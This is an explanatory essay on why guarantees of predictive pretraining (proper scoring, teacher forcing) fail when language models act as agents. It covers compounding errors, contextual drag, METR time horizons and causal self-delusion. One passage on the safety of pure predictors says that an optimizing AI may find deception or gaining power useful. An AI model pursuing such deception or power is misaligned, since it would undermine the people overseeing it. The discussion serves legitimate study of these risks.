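# What Predictive Pretraining Assumes and What Breaks When Models Act as Agents

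## What training on prediction takes for granted

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers adjust its parameters until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of existing writing, much of it from the web. In later stages, together called post-training, they turn the model into an assistant or an agent. An agent is a system whose outputs other software carries out as actions, and whose next inputs depend on what those actions did. Many of the theoretical guarantees for a trained predictor depend on features of pretraining that come automatically with existing text but not with an agent's work.

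### Next-token prediction and its score

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives a simplified example in which a model predicts the next token after "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

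Forecasts of single tokens combine into a forecast of a whole text by the chain rule of probability. For a text of n tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The rule is exact. It follows, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out, that some next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts whatever, including the texts that people produce when they plan or solve problems. Working one token at a time does not by itself limit what a model can express.

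The usual training score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses along a text add up to minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the whole text.

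The log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which matters for everything that follows. A scoring rule grades a forecast against an outcome. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose the four words follow the phrase with frequencies 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A model that reports those numbers has an average loss of 1.21. A model that exaggerates, reporting 0.90 for "all" and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for the rest, has a loss of only 0.11 when "all" turns up, but its losses on the other words raise its average to 1.87. A model that hedges by giving each word 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39. In general, if q stands for the true probabilities and p for the reported ones, reporting p instead of q raises the expected loss by the sum of qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all outcomes i.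 That sum is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Other scoring rules are also strictly proper, such as the Brier score, which uses squared errors. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains why the log loss dominates language modelling. It is the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Other rules also need the probabilities of texts that did not occur, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so no program could check them all. Shao and colleagues also trained models with the Brier score, applied token by token, and found that it could improve the text the models generated. Pretraining therefore relies more on propriety than on the logarithm itself.

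The proof of propriety compares different reports p against the same q, so it assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note that most work on scoring rules takes this for granted. They quote a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states the assumption explicitly: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is whoever pays for the forecast.) In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) apply the same condition to the whole theory. If the report changes the outcome, each p has its own q, and the inequality no longer shows that an honest report gets the best expected score. We then have to ask whether any forecast is a fixed point,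 meaning that it is accurate once its own effect is counted.

### A text that stays as it is

In pretraining the condition holds automatically, because the corpus supplies both the model's input and the correct answer, and the model's forecast changes neither. Suppose the model is given "So long and thanks for" and puts most of its probability on "all", but the next word in the corpus is "the". The training program records the loss, discards the forecast and gives the model "So long and thanks for the" as its next input. Jurafsky and Martin call this method teacher forcing, in which the model always gets the correct history instead of its own previous guess.

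During pretraining, a forecast affects only the model. The program uses the loss to adjust the parameters, so a bad forecast on page one changes the forecasts for page two, but not the text itself. Because the model can't influence the text, it can lower its loss only by matching the text more closely.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish teacher forcing from generation, in which the model's input includes its own previous outputs. Both are called next-token prediction, but they fail in different ways. Teacher forcing can itself keep a model from learning to plan. In one of their tests, the model had to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named endpoint. The only hard step was the first, choosing the branch. Training revealed the correct route up to each point, so the model could get every later step by looking up the next link, and it never learned to choose the right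 branch. A low average loss on real text can therefore hide a failure to plan, although this task was designed to expose that failure and ordinary prose gives more varied clues.

The text also comes from people, who wrote it for their own reasons and often knew things they left off the page. Similarly, a driver in a recording brakes because of something ahead, so anyone predicting the recording can treat the braking as a sign of an obstacle and will usually be right.

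### From predictor to agent

Prediction usually continues into the first stage of post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the typical order. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. The model is still predicting existing text, usually under the same log loss. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The judgement may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

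To train agents, developers have added a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip company NVIDIA does this. The paper notes that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. NVIDIA's midtraining mixture is mostly material from software projects, but a tenth of it is recorded agent sessions. The full collection has over a million of these sessions, from more than ten agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Although the sessions were a small part of the mixture, they produced most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software. After identical fine-tuning, a model without midtraining solved 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 60.5% for one midtrained without the agent sessions and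 63.5% for one midtrained with them.

A pretraining run typically scores the model's predictions of everything in a document, but the loss on these sessions covers only what the agent wrote. It leaves out what the tools returned, because training on those responses made the later results worse. The model therefore learns to reproduce the agent's side of the exchange without being scored on how well it predicts the world's response.

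Reinforcement learning then removes the reference text. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), for example, a small open model learned to control a simulated robot by writing code. In each round, the current model attempted 16 tasks eight times each. An attempt earned 1 if it passed the task's success check and 0 otherwise, and the training program compared it with the other seven attempts at the same task. The program then applied the resulting update to every token the model had generated in the attempt, including both reasoning and code. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) takes a similar approach to coding agents, building each task from a description, a working copy of a software project and a verifier made of tests, some of which must go from failing to passing while others must keep passing. Such episodes are on-policy data, meaning text from the model's own behaviour, and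 their tokens are scored by what they bring about rather than by comparison with what an author wrote.

A model becomes an agent through a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and turns its outputs into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of calls.

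Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical case. A user types "fix the failing tests". The model calls for a test run, and the error messages are added to its context. It requests the relevant source files, then issues an edit, which the scaffold writes to disk, and runs the tests again. If the edit repaired one function and broke another, the new error message is real and the model has to interpret it correctly, but the message would not exist if the model had written a different line. The model's request for the edit also stays in the prompt. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, which in an early version of Codex was a summary written by the model. In a long session, the model can therefore end up working from its own account of what it did.

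### The assumptions and how an agent breaks them

Comparing pretraining with this cycle shows that pretraining depends on five assumptions. An agent breaks them through its context, the world, the corpus and the reward.

| Assumption in pretraining | What happens with an agent | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Others wrote the context. | The context fills with the model's own outputs and their results. | Context |
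| Someone who knew what the authors knew took the past actions. | The model took them, often without that knowledge. | Context |
| Outcomes do not depend on the forecast. | A scaffold executes the output, and the next observation depends on it. | World |
| The corpus does not describe the predictor. | Later training text contains records of AI agents and writing about them. | Corpus |
| The score never rewards influence. | Reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their results. | Reward |

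The two assumptions about context fail for separate reasons. The first is that the model makes errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the familiar worry that a system trained to predict an expert's recorded actions will make small deviations that lead it into situations the recordings do not cover. Language models show a related effect, self-conditioning, in which earlier errors in the context make further errors more likely. The second reason would remain even if the model made no errors. Prediction from past observations is optimal in expectation under the log loss, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this guarantee no longer holds once the model chooses the actions itself. The driver's braking was evidence of an obstacle, but a model that brakes because drivers often brake at such points has learned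 nothing about the road by doing so. It has to treat its action as an intervention, something set from outside that gives it information about effects but not causes.

The routes also differ in speed and in how much control developers have over them. The context and world routes open within a single session, as soon as a scaffold is attached, without changing the model's parameters. The corpus route operates from one generation of models to the next, and it is already open, since earlier AI agents produced the sessions in NVIDIA's mixture. Reward is the route that developers open on purpose, because they want agents that succeed at tasks.

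How much this matters for safety depends on the long-standing claim that a system that only predicts is safer than one that pursues results. A predictor outputs probabilities and is judged only on their accuracy. An optimizer selects outputs for their effects, so deception or gaining power may be useful to it for almost any goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defends a current version of the claim. It argues that a system can forecast what agents will do, and what would follow from an action, without choosing its own outputs to steer events, provided that its training is consequence-invariant, meaning that no update or selection depends on what happens after a prediction is released. The paper does not extend this reassurance to today's language models, since Bengio, Richardson and colleagues think that pretraining on human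 writing plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives and that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the problem worse. Their guarantee also covers only the predictor, leaving open whether an agent built on top of it would be safe.

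## How errors grow when a model reads its own output

During pretraining, teacher forcing always gives the model the correct history, so the model never practices continuing from its own mistakes, as it must when it generates text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If one mistake makes others more likely or more serious, the result is compounding error. An agent's mistakes can also include commands it ran and files it changed.

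### The simplest estimate

Suppose a task takes t steps, the model gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The probability of success is then p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. To find the length H of task that the model completes with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693 steps.

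| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The best-known pessimistic view comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means generating text token by token.) He argued that if every token has some small chance of sending an answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. If each token had a 99.9% chance of keeping the answer on course, a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time.

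Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When p is close to 1, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle tasks ten times as long. If p rises from 99% to 99.9%, for example, that length grows tenfold, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. For the length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, p has to rise from 0.5 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96, so each doubling takes a smaller increase in p than the one before. Progress can therefore look slow on short questions while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

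Both readings assume that p stays constant throughout a task and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the first. A more basic question is what determines p in a model trained to predict, and whether p has to stay constant as tasks get longer.

### When imitation errors grow with the square of the length

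The oldest theory of this problem is about behaviour cloning, which trains a system to predict an expert's recorded action in each situation. Next-token prediction is a special case where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Suppose an expert earns one point at every step, and a learner makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step while it remains in situations that the expert's records cover. If a mistake lost the learner only that step's point, it would lose 0.1 points on average over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. But if the first mistake takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar, like a car drifting off the road, and it earns nothing from then on, its average loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss because a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake loses more points on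 average. This is why the standard bound on the loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell with proving in 2010 that this worst case can occur even with only three possible situations. One remedy is on-policy training, in which the learner acts and an expert corrects it in the situations it reaches.

Foster and colleagues reply that the quadratic growth partly reflects the kind of loss that the older analysis used, which counts wrong actions one step at a time. Training with the log loss instead selects the model that makes the complete recorded sequences most probable. Suppose the expert is one of the N models that training can choose from, and that there are n recorded sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

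D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n,

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are the model's and the expert's, over complete sequences. The length of the sequences does not appear in the bound. On any measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1, the model's average is at most D below the expert's. If ln(N/δ) is 50 and there are 10,000 sequences, D is at most 0.1, so the model loses at most 0.1 in quality whether the sequences have a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

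This is compatible with the p^t formula, but p cannot be constant. If the chance of an error anywhere in the sequence has a fixed ceiling, the error rate per step must be lower for longer sequences. The guarantee also applies only to sequences of the same length as those in the training data, and an agent's session may be much longer than any of them.

It also requires that the model use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and that the total reward stay within a fixed range. If the expert instead earns a point at every step, the shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length, provided the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can still grow with the square of the length, unless bad actions are recoverable. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game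 BeamRider. With rewards scaled to remove the direct effect of length, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks. A simplified experiment with language generation gave mostly consistent results.

The most doubtful condition for a language model is that the expert is among the models that training can choose from. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when it fails, which statisticians call misspecification. A network of limited size can't represent everything that shapes the text of the internet, and a small model trained to copy a large one may lack the capacity to do so. Misspecification also arises when the expert acted on information missing from the record. (In that case there is the further danger of self-delusion, in which the model treats its own actions as evidence for what it never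 observed.)

Under misspecification, when no available model matches the expert exactly, the error again depends on sequence length. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best available model lies within a squared distance ε² of the expert, but training with the log loss selects one whose squared distance is at least on the order of ε²H, up to a ceiling, where H is the sequence length. If ε² is 0.001 and the sequence is a thousand tokens long, the selected model may have little in common with the expert. In the extreme case, an otherwise excellent model gives zero probability to a single recorded sequence, which makes its log loss infinite, so training rejects it.

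Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that changing the loss can't fully solve this. With any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, the error in some cases grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. A different statistical method can avoid this growth using the same training data, but it requires a kind of optimisation that is impractical for large models. For a simplified class of language models, they show that efficient algorithms can reduce the growth but not eliminate it, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

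In these worst-case results, errors compound because of limits on what the model can represent. The results don't establish how quickly a real language model deteriorates.

### A running sum over a hundred turns

To measure this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one or more words and has to add their numbers to a running total. In their example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, so the first total is 57. Then "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring the total to −39.

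In the main experiment, open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant p would produce that result only if it were about 0.955, which is well below the model's accuracy at the start.

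Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. When they separately tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers, the models remained almost perfect over long runs. The decline came from having to maintain the total while doing both.

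Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills with mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the models in the main experiment did worse at turn 100 than at the start, a drop due to length alone. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the fraction of wrong answers rose, and this additional loss is called self-conditioning.

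Larger models overcame only the first problem. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they became less accurate as it filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, since in both cases the model produces the most likely continuation of its context. This is the right way to predict existing text. A page with several wrong sums probably contains more, so a model will predict the page better if it infers that the writer is less reliable at arithmetic. That inference causes problems only when the model is the writer and the user wants the correct total.

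Thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out reasoning before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the context towards succeeding at the task, or the models may have ignored the history. The software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers in the reasoning that the researchers inspected.

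The second explanation has some independent support, because deleting all but the most recent turns also helped models that did not think. Deleting turns works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a programming agent with no record of the repairs it had already tried might repeat them.

Less drastic measures did not solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues asked Gemma 3 models to reason step by step and filled the history with worked examples of such reasoning, but the models still self-conditioned. Telling them to recheck the earlier total before each answer helped at first, but the extra text used up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the instruction and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

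A running sum is far simpler than an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) resembled self-conditioning. For example, one shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are rough and were made by hand. They don't establish that one mistake caused the next, because a hard task could produce both and there was no comparison run without the earlier errors.

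### Failed attempts at the same problem

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that thinking does not make models immune to errors in their context. This matters for current agents, since most of them think. The study tested 11 reasoning models on 8 tasks covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each model attempted the problems with nothing else in its context, and again with one or two incorrect solutions in the prompt. In the second case, the model had instructions to check each solution step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then solve the problem.

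The drafts came from whichever three open models did best on the task, so they were plausible attempts. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. Most open models' scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, with 16 attempts at each.

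| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75 | 98.75 | 95.00 |
| GPT-5 | 88.75 | 88.13 | 86.25 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.75 | 67.50 | 63.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.00 | 41.25 | 30.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88 | 17.50 | 21.25 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its accuracy, while the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. But with one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost about 6 points on problems from the 2025 examination and about as many on problems from another 2025 contest, while Gemini 3 Pro lost about 4 points on the first set and nothing on the second. Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on mathematics because of the cost, so how those models would do on the other tasks, where the open models had some of their largest losses, is unknown. On the general-knowledge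 questions, for instance, Qwen3-32B fell from 70.62% to 40.53% with one wrong draft.

Correct drafts generally improved the results, so the longer prompt can't be the whole explanation. The models also seem to have followed the structure of the wrong drafts. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24; given 1, 2, 4 and 8, one answer is (8 − 2) × 4 × 1. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, and the difference between two attempts is measured by the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, the attempts the models made after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than the attempts they made without one.

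Identifying a draft as wrong does not always stop a model from repeating the draft's approach. When Cheng and colleagues stated in the prompt that the draft was incorrect and warned against copying its answer, the losses remained large on every task except general knowledge. They also examined only the attempts in which a model had itself declared the draft incorrect. In these, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes beat their results without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 28.5% on the AIME 2024 problems, although this selection should have favoured it.

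Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found a mistake in a draft. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems when given one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.88% it reached with no draft. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. An agent's history contains both useful results and mistakes, so this trade-off would hurt its performance.

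### Why thinking helped in one experiment and not the other

The two findings look contradictory, and the choice of models does not explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues also ran Qwen3 with thinking switched on, and Qwen3-32B lost 24 points on the AIME 2024 problems when given one wrong draft.

Part of the explanation is how the errors were presented to the model. In the running-sum task, they appeared as the model's own earlier turns, while in Cheng and colleagues' tests they appeared in the prompt as drafts to assess. Who wrote the errors matters less than this contrast suggests, since Sinha and colleagues wrote the false histories themselves and some of the drafts came from the model being tested. Contextual drag also appears when a model works only from its own attempts. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas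 a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

Whether the model had to work through the errors probably matters more. In the running-sum task, each earlier turn contained only a number and each new turn posed an easy addition, so a thinking model could work out the answer with little reference to the history. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the draft was a worked solution to the problem at hand, and the instructions required the model to go through it. Thinking protects a model less when it has to reason through its old mistakes than when it can avoid them.

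An agent faces both situations. When it renames a hundred files one after another, its history resembles the running sum. After three failed repairs to the same fault, its context holds three wrong solutions to the problem it is still trying to solve, which is much closer to contextual drag. But unlike the models in either experiment, an agent can rerun the tests and learn something new.

### How long a task agents can now complete

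The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long human experts take, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate against those times. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

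By late 2026, the horizon for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached tasks that take a person about a working week, and it was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

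The exact lengths are uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that were long enough, though it has since added much longer ones. The trend is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

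If each minute of human work counts as one step in the p^t argument, an agent with a horizon of 110 minutes makes one fatal error in about 160 steps. For a horizon of a 40-hour week, or 2,400 steps, it would have to make only one in about 3,500, which is a p of 0.9997. This is only an approximation, because minutes are not steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, and that agents often take fewer actions than people do. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

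More importantly, an agent can reach this p without making so few mistakes. If it slips with probability e at each step and repairs a fraction c of its slips, its chance of success is (1 − e(1 − c))^t. An agent that slips once in a hundred steps and repairs 97% of its slips would do about as well as one that slips once in 3,300 and repairs none. A programming agent has good opportunities for repair, because it can see from a failed test that something is wrong. In these terms, self-conditioning and contextual drag raise e, the chance of a further slip, and lower c, the chance of a successful repair.

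METR's detailed results also contradict a single constant p. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task of this length, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Its failures therefore depended mostly on the task rather than on an accumulation of random slips.

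*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes. With a constant p, the horizon at 50% would be 3.1 times as long, or about 78 minutes, but the real ratio was 5.5. A set of tasks of mixed difficulty would produce this pattern, because some long tasks are well within a model's ability while some short ones are beyond it.

LeCun's conclusion depends on p staying far enough below 1 and on errors being irreparable. The horizon has grown from under two hours to a working week in less than two years, which is strong evidence that these conditions don't both hold. The arithmetic still applies when many separate pieces of work must all be right. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people or models. But an agent that solved 99% of such problems, with nobody checking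 its answers, would get all thousand right only about once in 23,000 attempts.

The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did markedly worse on the work in METR's update that depends on judgement. METR staff found no model-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This fits the idea that much of the gain comes from models repairing their own errors, because no test fails when an agent has a poor research idea. Training could explain the difference equally well, since reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer.

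For ordinary work the horizon may be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the grading covers the overall quality of the work rather than only whether it passes an automatic check. An agent is also less likely to notice a mistake that no automatic check would catch, so the mistake can stay in the context as a premise for everything the agent does next.

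## When a model takes its own actions as evidence

The errors discussed so far begin with a wrong prediction. But a model that predicts an expert's recorded actions perfectly can still be a bad agent because of self-delusion. It takes its own action as evidence of something only the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues explain this with a small game called prize-or-frog.

### Two boxes

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of these games, which show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Let θ stand for the box with the prize, a for the box opened and o for its contents.

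The records contain only two kinds of game, box 1 followed by a prize and box 2 followed by a prize. The best possible predictor therefore gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert moves. Once the expert has opened a box, the predictor gives the prize a probability of 1. Both forecasts are correct, and no predictor could get a lower log loss on the expert's games.

When the model plays, it draws a box from its own forecast, as a language model draws a token, and gets box 1. That choice becomes part of its history, and the model forecasts what the box contains. From its training, it gives P(prize | a) = 1, as it would have for box 2. But the model picked the box at random, so the correct probability is 1/2. In half of its games it will find a frog, an outcome to which it gave zero probability. More records of the expert wouldn't help, because the forecast already fits them perfectly.

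### Seeing an action and choosing one

A model that takes its own actions as evidence confuses conditioning with intervention. Conditioning on an action means looking only at the cases in which it happened and asking what else was true in them. Intervening means setting the action from outside and asking what follows. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, and therefore about the rain, but a person who turns it on makes the pavement wetter without learning anything about the season.

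In the same way, the expert's choice of box is evidence about θ because θ caused it. Once a player has chosen a box and seen what is inside, the two ways of updating give these posteriors, or revised probabilities:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over both values of θ makes the probabilities add up to 1.) The intervention drops one factor, P(a | θ), which is the probability that the expert would choose this box if the prize were in box θ. When the expert chose, that factor is real evidence. When the model chose without knowing θ, its choice was equally likely wherever the prize was, so it can't help to locate the prize. Before the box is open, the correct forecast averages over both possibilities:

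P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The table compares the two methods after the model has chosen box 1.

| What the model has seen | Probability that the prize is in box 1, by conditioning | The same, by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1/2 |
| The prize | 1 | 1 |
| The frog | Undefined (0/0) | 0 |

The entry is undefined because the expert never opens the wrong box, so the records rule out the event that has just occurred. If the expert opened the wrong box once in a hundred games, conditioning would give 0.99 before the box was open and 0 after a frog appeared. The observation would then correct the delusion at once. The delusion does more damage when observations arrive slowly or reveal little about the hidden fact.

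### Acting on a guess and learning from the result

A model that treats its actions as interventions can still guess by drawing its action from its forecast. Ortega and colleagues show that this is the same as drawing a value of θ according to the model's current probabilities and then doing what the expert would do if that value were true. This procedure is Thompson sampling, a well-known way to balance trying out options against using the one that looks best. The model must update its probabilities only on the results of the guess, not on the guess itself. Under broad conditions, its behaviour then converges to the expert's.

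A second example from the same paper uses five slot machines and has noisier results. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Compared with any other machine, the loss makes machine 3 a third as likely to be the best (0.25 against 0.75). If the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice makes machine 3 six times as likely (0.6 against 0.1). Together, the loss and the choice double the odds. The probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% after a loss, when it should fall to about 8%.

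Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with each method. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best machine in only one run. In another, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five of the twenty rounds. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines early on and played the best machine almost every time in the last five rounds of all three runs.

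To make this correction, a modeller has to know the causal structure, which they can't learn from records of the expert. In a different game, the player might choose first and a host then put the prize in the chosen box. The records would look the same, with a prize after every choice. But in this game the choice determines where the prize is, so P(prize | do(a)) is 1. The right forecast depends on whether the hidden fact came before or after the action.

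### Training with an expert present

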